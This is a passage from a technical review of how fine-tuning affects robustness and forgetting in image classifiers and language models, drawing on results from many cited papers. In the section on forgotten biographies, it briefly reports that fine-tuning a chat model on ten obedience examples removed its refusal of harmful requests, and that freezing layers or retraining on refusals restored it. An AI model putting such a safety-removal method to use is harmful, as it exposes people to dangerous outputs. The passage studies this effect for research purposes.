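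The theorem assumes that training runs to convergence and that the loss has a minimum, which it does only if no set of weights classifies every training example correctly. Deep networks often do fit every example, as Sagawa and colleagues' network did on Waterbirds. The theorem is therefore only a guide to what might happen in such networks.

### Why a second layer matters

In logistic regression the features are the inputs themselves, so training cannot distort them. In the two-layer linear model, the features of an input outside S also stay fixed, but the head applied to them changes.

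Suppose pretraining has learned the correct rule for an old task, y = x₁ + x₂, and the new task is y = 2x₁ + x₂. The fine-tuning data contain one example, (1, 0) with label 2. A one-layer model moves from weights of (1, 1) to (2, 1), so it still correctly predicts 1 on (0, 1). A two-layer model starts with the feature b = (1, 1)/√2 and the head v = √2. Balancedness keeps v² − b₁² at 3/2, so fitting the example requires v ≈ 1.70 and b₁ ≈ 1.18. Since b₂ stays at about 0.707, the prediction on (0, 1) rises to 1.70 × 0.707 ≈ 1.20, when the correct value is 1.

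Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare a fine-tuned network with one trained from scratch, whereas Kumar and colleagues compare it with a linear probe, so both theories can be right about the same network. On Living-17, pretraining helped with the unfamiliar subtypes, but full fine-tuning lost part of that benefit.

### Testing the rule on ImageNet

To test whether the rule holds for real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the usual trend line to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet. They then measured the effective robustness (accuracy above that line) of 55 models pretrained on other data and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion captioned images. None of the 55 was more than 1.80 points above the line on ImageNetV2, but some were far above it on the drawings of ImageNet-Sketch.

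These two test sets differ in many ways, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues also built four shifts of their own.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Kind | Effective robustness from pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour tint specific to their category, half a random one | All have a random tint | In-support | Close to zero |
| Category frequency | 500 categories are four times as common as the other 500 | The proportions are reversed | In-support | Close to zero |
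| Unseen tint | No tint | Random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

In experiments with two pretrained vision transformers, one of them from CLIP, LP-FT did no better than ordinary full fine-tuning on the in-support shifts. For CLIP, starting from the zero-shot classifier did no better either. If these failures had come from distortion, a probed head should have prevented some of them. But LP-FT fits its first head to the same biased data, so it cannot correct that bias.

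There were two exceptions. When 90% of the training images had a category-specific tint, the pretrained networks showed some effective robustness. Images with a random tint were so rare that the networks had to generalise from a few examples, which is close to extrapolation. Very gentle fine-tuning from the zero-shot start also preserved robustness to the spurious tint, but it generally lowered accuracy on both the original and the shifted images.

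### Dividing natural shifts

Natural shifts are rarely of one kind, since some drawings look much more like photographs than others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet images from those of a shifted dataset, and used its calibrated probabilities to estimate

p_train(x) / p_shift(x) = [P(train | x) / P(shift | x)] × [P(shift) / P(train)].

They counted an image as out-of-support if this ratio was below 0.2.

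| Dataset | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Effective robustness from pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Very small on both parts |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Much larger on the out-of-support part |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | Much larger on the out-of-support part |

The out-of-support images were also harder, which left more room for improvement. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues reweighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support images, the difference shrank but remained large.

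The evidence from ImageNet-Sketch is thin, because 162 images represent the in-support part of a dataset with 1,000 categories. The cut-off is also questionable, because a low ratio means that an image is much more common in the shifted data, but it could still occur in training. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set and 50% in the test set. If waterbirds as a whole are equally common in both, the ratio is 0.1, and the rule would classify the standard example of an in-support shift as out-of-support.

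ImageNetV2 may show the same problem. The method placed four-fifths of it out of support, but the in-support and out-of-support images look alike, and pretraining barely helped on either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNetV2 is harder but requires little extrapolation.

### Combining pretraining with a correction for bias

If pretraining helps with new inputs and debiasing helps with misleading proportions in the training data, they should correct different errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, by training on images from 2002 to 2012 and testing on images from 2016 and 2017. They measured accuracy in the region where each network did worst, so the test covered both later images and under-represented places.

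A CLIP ResNet-50 fine-tuned with LP-FT had more effective robustness than networks trained from scratch. So did a network trained from scratch whose head was refitted with DFR, and combining the two methods gave the most. Pretraining and DFR corrected errors on sets of images that overlapped little, and the combination corrected most of both sets. However, the experiment does not fully separate the two effects, because the refit used validation images from outside the training distribution, so the new head could have adapted to the later dates as well as to the regions.

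In another experiment, they fine-tuned CLIP to recognise blond hair using only 64 images. Half were CelebA photographs of women, and the other half were copies in which an image-editing model had changed the hair from blond to dark or the reverse. Gender, age and hairstyle therefore could not predict the label. The resulting network was accurate and had much higher effective robustness than CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA, even though the 64 images included no men.

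Debiasing is probably not the only reason the network fine-tuned on 64 edited images was robust. Sixteen passes through 64 images in batches of 64 take only 16 steps of gradient descent, whereas 16 passes through CelebA take at least 5,000. The network may therefore have stayed close to the zero-shot classifier it started from. A control with 16 steps on the biased images would show how much this mattered. Debiasing clearly did contribute, because networks trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust, though much less accurate, and they had no pretrained features to preserve.

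### Which layers need to change

Refitting the head tests whether the last layer causes the failure. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) extended this test to every part of the network. They trained a network on one distribution, then tuned a single block of layers on a small labelled set from the new distribution while keeping the others frozen. They sorted the shifts by whether the change was in the input (such as blur or noise), in intermediate features (such as new subtypes), or in the relation between features and labels.

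| Dataset | Before adaptation | All layers tuned | Best single block | Where the best block was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First block |
| ImageNet with corruptions | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First block |
| Living-17 | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle block |
| Entity-30 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle block |
| CIFAR-10 with exchanged labels | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |
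| Waterbirds | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
| CelebA | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

(The first figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are well below chance, so they are probably worst-group accuracies.)

The last layer was the best place to intervene on Waterbirds and CelebA, as the underutilisation account predicts. On the unfamiliar subtypes of Living-17 and Entity-30, intervening on a middle block worked better, which suggests that the original features did not suit the new subtypes perfectly. Lee and colleagues did not compare these features with those the network had before training, so we cannot tell from their result whether training damaged features that would have suited the new subtypes or never developed them.

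The advantage of a middle block over the last layer was clearer on natural images. With a CLIP vision transformer on FMoW, refitting the last layer raised accuracy only from 35.5% to 36.9%, whereas tuning the last three layers raised it to 44.9%. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from different hospitals, which differ in lighting, and this is close to a change in the input. Tuning only the initial embedding layer on this dataset gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for the last layer and 92.3% for the whole network.

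The two-layer linear model shows why. If a corruption turns every input x into Ax, and A is invertible, replacing the first layer B with BA⁻¹ undoes it. Changing only the head may not, because B can discard directions in the corrupted inputs that the correct prediction depends on. If instead every label is multiplied by t, multiplying the head by t is enough. Lee and colleagues also proved that tuning only the first layer can beat tuning everything when the new data are scarce. In the example where the first number counts double, training with the head frozen at √2 raises b₁ to √2 and leaves the prediction on (0, 1) at the correct value of 1.

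The pattern was checked on a fault in a known location by adding noise to the weights of one part of a CIFAR-10 network and then tuning one part at a time.

| Part tuned | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
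| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| All layers | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Replacing the head could not repair damage to earlier layers, but changing the third block fully compensated for a damaged head. The most useful part to tune is therefore not always the damaged part. If refitting the head fails, that is good evidence of a fault in an earlier layer, but the head may still be at fault even if tuning an earlier block works.

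### Frozen features that needed more than a new head

*How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) shows how much the choice of refit can matter for networks that approximate physical equations. Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues pretrained a convolutional network on 254,909 simulated flows to predict the airflow around wing sections. They then used 1,000 new simulations to adapt it to a differently designed family of wings. The range of speeds and angles stayed the same, so the main difference was the wing shapes.

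| Method | Error in predicted lift |
| --- | --- |
| Pretrained network, no adaptation | 0.495 |
| Trained from scratch on the new wings | 0.0537 |
| Normalisation layers and head refitted | 0.0566 |
| Pretrained weights frozen, small convolutional adapter added | 0.0412 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0387 |

Refitting the head and the normalisation layers, which rescale features inside the network, did no better than discarding the pretrained weights and training from scratch. In three further comparisons, which varied the choice of simulations and added a change in the physics, this refit did worse than training from scratch in two and about as well in the third.

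The pretrained features held the necessary information, but in a form that the head could not use. The adapter added only 5% more parameters and left every pretrained weight unchanged, yet it recovered 83% of full fine-tuning's advantage over training from scratch. The same adapter on a frozen network with random weights had an error of 0.1117, so most of the benefit came from the pretrained features.

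The comparison of methods uses a single draw of training data. It also tests adaptation with labelled examples from the new family, so it does not show that fine-tuning damaged anything. But it limits what we can conclude from a failed refit on a new kind of input, since a slightly more flexible refit may succeed.

### Shifts of both kinds at once

Some results already reported do not divide cleanly by kind of shift. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested networks on entirely new domains, yet a new head on the fine-tuned features usually recovered most of the lost accuracy. Conversely, Ye and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the bird features less useful on noisy Waterbirds, where the backgrounds changed only in their proportions.

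Pretraining also seems to help on ordinary Waterbirds, although the shift is in-support. In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023), networks trained from scratch averaged 65.1% accuracy but got 4.5% on the worst group, compared with 60% to 75% for pretrained ResNet-50s. A pretrained vision transformer in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) reached 89.3%. Much of this improvement may come from recognising birds better in general, which effective robustness is designed to discount. Waterbirds on land are also so rare in training that a network has to extrapolate from them, much as it did from the few randomly tinted images.

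Pretraining can also change which spurious features a network uses. *ModelDiff* (2022), which compares networks trained in different ways, found that ImageNet pretraining made Waterbirds classifiers less dependent on yellow as a sign of a landbird. But it also made them treat human faces in the background as a sign of a landbird, which was a new dependence.

Larger pretrained models also do not reliably avoid bias. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models. Model size correlated with ImageNet accuracy (0.68) but not with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.05), where both the background and a nearby object suggest the wrong type of car. The amount of pretraining data did correlate with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.41). The models were not fine-tuned, so the result concerns biases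 from pretraining and does not test the logistic-regression argument.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues constructed a mixed case from CIFAR-10. In training, 80% of the images had a tint specific to their category. In the test set, all the tints were random and every image had an unfamiliar black border. Pretraining and training on randomly tinted images each helped, and combining them gave the highest accuracy on the shifted test set. But the sets of images that the two methods corrected overlapped more than on FMoW, probably because every test image posed both problems. The combination also had less effective robustness than one of the two methods on its own.

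In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested such combinations on a much larger scale, with 26 methods and 168 pairs of training and test sets. Some pairs combined a spurious correlation with attribute values absent from training. For example, shape might be correlated with colour in the training images, while the test images also had new background colours. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the others, it largely determined the difficulty of the combination.

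They also found that a method that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, even if its designers intended it for only one. This is evidence against a strict division in which each kind of shift needs its own remedy. However, most of the methods trained the whole network, and better features could improve accuracy under every shift, regardless of the head's faults. Separating the two effects would require refitting the heads of these networks on balanced data, once with the familiar attribute values and once with the new ones.

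## Lost or unused abilities in fine-tuned language models

Refitting the head is a convenient test for classifiers, because each has a small head made for one task. It also worked for the text classifiers that Kirichenko and colleagues built on BERT. Most language models now generate text. The head of such a model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in a large vocabulary, and engineers usually keep it when they fine-tune.

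Kumar and colleagues traced distortion to a new head with random weights, so their explanation does not directly apply here. But distortion is still possible because a head that suits the old task may not suit the new one, as in the earlier linear example with a changed task.

A fine-tuned language model may also fail in a different way, by no longer doing something it did well before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that a single accuracy measurement cannot show whether training erased the knowledge or only hid it.

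### Tests that replace a new head

Researchers have used four other tests to find out whether an ability is still there.

| Test | What the researcher does | What success shows | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New prompt | Rewords the request and leaves the weights alone | The network can still do the task | Hints in the prompt may supply part of the answer |
| Probing | Fits a linear classifier to a hidden layer | The information is still decodable there | Later layers may be unable to use it |
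| Pruning | Deletes a few units | The remaining weights can still do the task | Choosing the units requires data from the old task |
| Brief retraining | Trains for a few steps on the old task | The ability was present or was cheap to relearn | It needs a control network that never had the ability |

A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. If no prompt recovers an ability, for example, nobody may have tried the right prompt.

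### A wrong guess about the task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) argue in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that many abilities remain in a language model after fine-tuning but go unused. Prompts are often ambiguous about the task, so the output depends on an implicit inference about which task is intended. On their account, fine-tuning shifts this inference towards the fine-tuning task, and a prompt unlike the fine-tuning data can recover the old ability.

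Suppose a pretrained model does an old task perfectly whenever it infers that the prompt calls for that task, and a certain prompt gives odds of 9 to 1 in the old task's favour. Fine-tuning then multiplies the odds of the new task by 100. The odds become 9 to 100, so the model does the old task only 8% of the time. For another prompt, the odds fall from 999 to 1 to 999 to 100, and the model still does the old task 91% of the time. Testing with the first prompt would suggest that the model has forgotten far more than testing with the second would, although its ability at the old task has not changed.

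This is close to feature underutilisation, except that the wrong weighting could arise anywhere in the network, not only in the head. The pattern seems to be the reverse of that in the image experiments, where networks failed on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, because the two sets of experiments tested different things. The image experiments tested the fine-tuned task on unfamiliar images, while Kotha and colleagues tested other tasks, which a model is more likely to confuse with the fine-tuned one when the prompts look alike.

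### Thin changes over old abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for hidden abilities in small transformers whose training they fully controlled. In the main experiment, they pretrained a network to count how often a given letter (a, b or c) occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b's. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the network could also get the right answer by counting the a's and adding 1.

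The method the network learned depended on its pretraining. When only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining involved counting b's, the fine-tuned network did well only on strings with the planted correlation. When the share was larger, it learned to count b's properly as long as some fine-tuning strings did not follow the correlation. As in Qiu and colleagues' image experiments, good pretrained features made the network less dependent on a spurious one.

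Jain and colleagues call a small change of the "add 1" kind a wrapper. If fine-tuning had only added a wrapper, the ability to count a's should still be underneath it, even in networks that no longer gave that count. They found evidence of this in two ways:

- Pruning just 5 to 15 neurons was enough for the network to count a's well again after fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. Accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell at the same time, as it should if those neurons formed the wrapper.
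- Linear probes could usually read the number of a's from the hidden layers about as well as in the pretrained network. Accuracy dropped only when the learning rate was ten times higher and b's had been rare in pretraining.

The exception suggests that more aggressive fine-tuning can make the old count harder to decode, as feature loss would.

Jain and colleagues also tested models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The models first learned to write stories with features such as a plot twist, and fine-tuning then discouraged twists. The researchers then trained the models to write twists again and compared them with a model that had never seen twists in pretraining.

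Before this retraining, four of the six fine-tuned models still put a twist in 31% to 69% of their stories, so they had not fully lost the behaviour. The other two started at the same rate of twists as the control, which makes them the best comparison.

| Model | Stories with a twist before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First fine-tuned model | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
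| Second fine-tuned model | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both fine-tuned models recovered faster than the control, so they had retained something useful. But the control also improved from 12% to 31% in 30 steps, so part of the early recovery did not require earlier experience of twists. The percentages are also noisy. One of the other models fell from 88% after 30 steps to 50% after 300.

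### Forgotten biographies

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used invented facts to separate knowledge from the ability to apply it. They trained a language model from random weights on statements giving details of 100,000 fictional people, such as their birthdays, universities and employers. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people, and finally about 20,000 new people.

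Within the first 150 steps on the new people, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on this second half returned to nearly 100% if they stopped the new training after 150 steps, and to 96% if they let it finish. (The recovered figures require the whole answer to match, while the 10% counts only its first token, so the comparison if anything understates the recovery.)

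They call this spurious forgetting. On their account, the model kept its knowledge but lost its task alignment, meaning its ability to apply that knowledge to the task. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the original question training had, which suggests that those steps mainly undid that training.

The changes in the features seemed to begin in the lowest layers and spread upwards, so Zheng and colleagues tried freezing those layers.

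| Method | Accuracy on the original people |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11% |
| Penalty on changing weights that mattered for the old task | 13% |
| Subtracting part of the weight change | 23% |
| Freezing the lowest layers | 44% |
| Mixing in 20% of the old questions | 77% |
| Mixing in 50% of the old questions | 81% |

(Every model in the table scored above 99% on the new people.)

Freezing helped a good deal, but it left more than half of the original questions unanswered, even though ordinary fine-tuning had preserved nearly all of the underlying facts. The results are strong evidence against loss of knowledge, but they do not distinguish underutilisation from distortion, because the recovery test retrained the model and could have repaired its features as well as how it used them.

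Larger models also benefited from freezing, but the best number of layers depended on the task. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot from Meta, on ten examples of an assistant that obeys every instruction. The model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to almost 100%, but only to about 1% when the bottom six layers were frozen. When they taught LLaMA-3-8B successive sets of new facts, freezing one layer once it had learned the first set raised accuracy from 62% to 71%, but freezing six layers throughout lowered it to 51%.

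*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that such failures are reversible because task alignment affects little more than the first few tokens of an answer. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (October 2026), it is still unclear what hides the knowledge.

### Present or cheap to relearn

Fast recovery alone does not prove that a language model kept an ability through fine-tuning. The model could have lost the ability completely and rebuilt it quickly from general features that remained. The Dominoes experiments showed that features learned for one task can also serve an unrelated one.

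After LLaMA-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on ten examples of obedience, Zheng and colleagues retrained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and its safety score rose from 0% back to about 99%. But a model that had never learned to refuse might also learn to do so from ten examples. The score measures only how often the model resists harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get 100%.

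The experiment with fictional people is much harder to explain as new learning. One person's birthday cannot be inferred from other people's, so retraining on half of the people could not have taught the model the facts about the rest, and those facts must have survived in its weights.

That argument works for arbitrary facts but not for skills, because a network can learn a skill from examples. For skills, the best evidence is a comparison with a network that never had the skill. Jain and colleagues' control for the counting task was pretrained to count b's and then trained to count a's. It needed 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and did so only at the higher learning rate.

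A network that had first learned to count a's, and had seen many b's in pretraining, regained the skill after 100 to 1,000 steps of retraining. A network that had seen few b's needed about 3,000 steps, only a third fewer than the control, so retraining alone would be weak evidence that its ability had survived. The pruning result is stronger evidence because deleting neurons does not train the remaining ones, although the researchers chose which neurons to delete by their effect on the old task.

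### Longer pretraining and fragile weights

The strongest evidence of damage concerns models that have been pretrained for a long time. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. (Springer and Raghunathan worked on both this study and the one on implicit inference, so the two accounts do not come from rival groups.)

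More pretraining always improved the model before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, however, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on general benchmarks. It was no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues did not see this reversal in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

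The checkpoints came from a single training run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in amount of pretraining. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They measured damage by perplexity on ordinary web text, which is low when a model predicts the next token well.

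At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining. Choosing the learning rate that works best for the new task, as engineers normally do, helped in some cases. Even with this tuning, longer pretraining eventually worsened perplexity on web text after four of the six fine-tuning tasks, and performance on the new task itself in two.

Higher perplexity could partly reflect an error in inferring the task. For instance, a model fine-tuned on mathematics might treat every text as a mathematics problem. But when Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights instead of fine-tuning, models with longer pretraining again degraded more. Noise does not train a model to favour any particular task, so implicit inference alone cannot easily explain this fragility.

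A two-layer linear network shows how it can arise. Pretraining learns features in order of size, starting with the largest. If each layer is a d × d matrix and the noise has standard deviation γ, learning a feature of size σ reduces the squared error by σ² but adds about

2dγ²σ

to the error caused by the noise. The extra error arises because noise in one layer multiplies the weights of the other, and these have to grow for the network to learn the feature. With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, a feature of size 5 reduces the error by 25 and adds 10, so it is worth learning. A feature of size 1 reduces it by 1 and adds 2, so the noisy network would have done better without it.

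Fine-tuning has a similar effect in this model. Suppose a feature should have size 1 for the pretraining task and 3 for the new task. If pretraining stops before the network learns the feature, its size stays at zero through fine-tuning, which leaves a squared error of 1 on the pretraining task. If pretraining continues until the network learns the feature, fine-tuning moves its size from 1 to 3, and the error on the pretraining task is (3 − 1)² = 4. Here, the extra pretraining makes the fine-tuned network worse at the pretraining task.

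Even in this example, the feature is still present rather than lost. It is three times its proper strength, which refitting the last layer could correct. Perplexity and benchmark scores show that fine-tuning harmed some models more than others, but not whether a new prompt or a short retraining would have undone the harm.

### Abilities that a model acquires late

The order in which a model learns things also affects how well it retains them. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages. In one version, they trained a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then on texts about music, and finally on 200 million tokens of chemistry. They wanted to know how much the chemistry training would damage what the model had learned about music.

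Feng and colleagues varied how much of the music data they also included in the first stage. The full music set had between 30 and 300 million tokens, at most about 3% as many as the web text. This early exposure made almost no difference to the loss on music immediately after the second stage. But after the training on chemistry, models with more early exposure had a lower loss on music. They found the same kind of benefit in four combinations of music, chemistry and instruction data, and a similar pattern in models with 1 billion parameters.

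Training on more music in total cannot explain all of the benefit. In another experiment, every model was trained on the music data once, and only the timing varied. Moving some of that data into the first stage made the model worse at music before it was trained on chemistry and better afterwards.

Their explanation uses the same kind of two-layer linear network. Some features are useful only for music, and a model that sees no music in pretraining does not learn them. Each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weights, so a feature whose weights are zero in both layers never receives a gradient. The second stage can then fit the music data only by changing features that web text and chemistry also use. This distorts those features for web text, and the chemistry stage later overwrites the changes.

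A network exposed to music during pretraining has separate features for it. The chemistry inputs do not activate these features, so fine-tuning does not change them, just as it does not change features outside the span of the training data in Kumar and colleagues' theory. A small amount of music can be enough. If a music feature has size β and music makes up a fraction α of the pretraining data, the network learns the feature once its effective size, αβ, exceeds a threshold.

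The claim that absent features stay absent holds only if their weights are effectively zero. In Boursier and Flammarion's experiments, a ReLU unit that started near zero learned a new feature during fine-tuning, sometimes without much harm to the old ones. Real language models may therefore have more ways to avoid distortion than the linear theory allows. The language-model experiments measured loss on held-out text, so they show that early exposure protected performance on music, but not whether models without that exposure lost their knowledge of music or only stopped using it.

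### Less likely answers in a better order

Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, examined the output probabilities directly. They fine-tuned three small models (Pythia-410M, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen3-0.6B) to classify the sentiment of film reviews with one-word answers, and then to sort news stories by topic. If S is the set of answers to the old task, the loss on a correct answer y splits exactly into two parts:

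−log p(y | x) = −log p(y | x, answer in S) − log p(S | x).

The first part, confusion, is large when the model gives a wrong old answer more probability than the right one. The second, leakage, is large when the model gives most of the probability to tokens that are not old answers.

For example, suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the wrong one 30%. After further training, it gives them 9% and 1%. The loss rises from 0.51 to 2.41 because the right answer has become less likely, but that answer is now nine times as likely as the wrong one, up from twice as likely.

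In experiments by Ruscio and colleagues, leakage rose in all 18 runs, while confusion fell in 16. In the three Pythia runs where the new task had its own answer words, accuracy on the old task fell to zero. When the researchers considered only the two old answers, the same models were correct 63%, 78% and 81% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the models retained useful information about sentiment, particularly in the last two runs. This fits the account that fine-tuning changes which task the model performs.

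Part of the cause was the optimiser, Adam, which combines the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones. In all 13 runs analysed step by step, the current gradient tended to preserve the probability of the old answers, while the stored gradients tended to reduce it. The harmful stored gradients came mostly from five or more steps earlier in the new task.

Clearing this average partway through training, while keeping the next step the same size, reduced the final loss on the old task in all six Adam comparisons. For Pythia, accuracy on the old task rose by 6.3 points, but accuracy at choosing between the two old answers rose by only 0.1 points. The reset therefore mainly made the old answers more likely, rather than helping the model choose between them. Much of the benefit for Pythia may also have come from learning the new task more slowly, since the benefit nearly disappeared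 when Ruscio and colleagues compared models that had learned the new task equally well.

A supporting experiment on OLMo-1B shows that behaviour can change greatly without a corresponding change in the geometry of the features. Ruscio and colleagues chose one training step that had sharply raised the loss on an old task. They rotated the first-layer activations to match their earlier orientation as closely as possible, using one set of examples to find the rotation and another to test it. This undid most of the rise in loss and restored accuracy on the old task to its previous level.

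A rotation leaves all distances between activations unchanged, so the information was there both before and after the repair, and CKA would rate the two sets of activations as identical. The repair changed how well the activations suited the later layers, so the original failure was closer to distortion than to loss. The average distance to the original activations even grew slightly as the behaviour recovered. But this was the most successful case. Similar rotations elsewhere in OLMo sometimes partly restored the behaviour and sometimes damaged it further, and in Pythia they made little difference.
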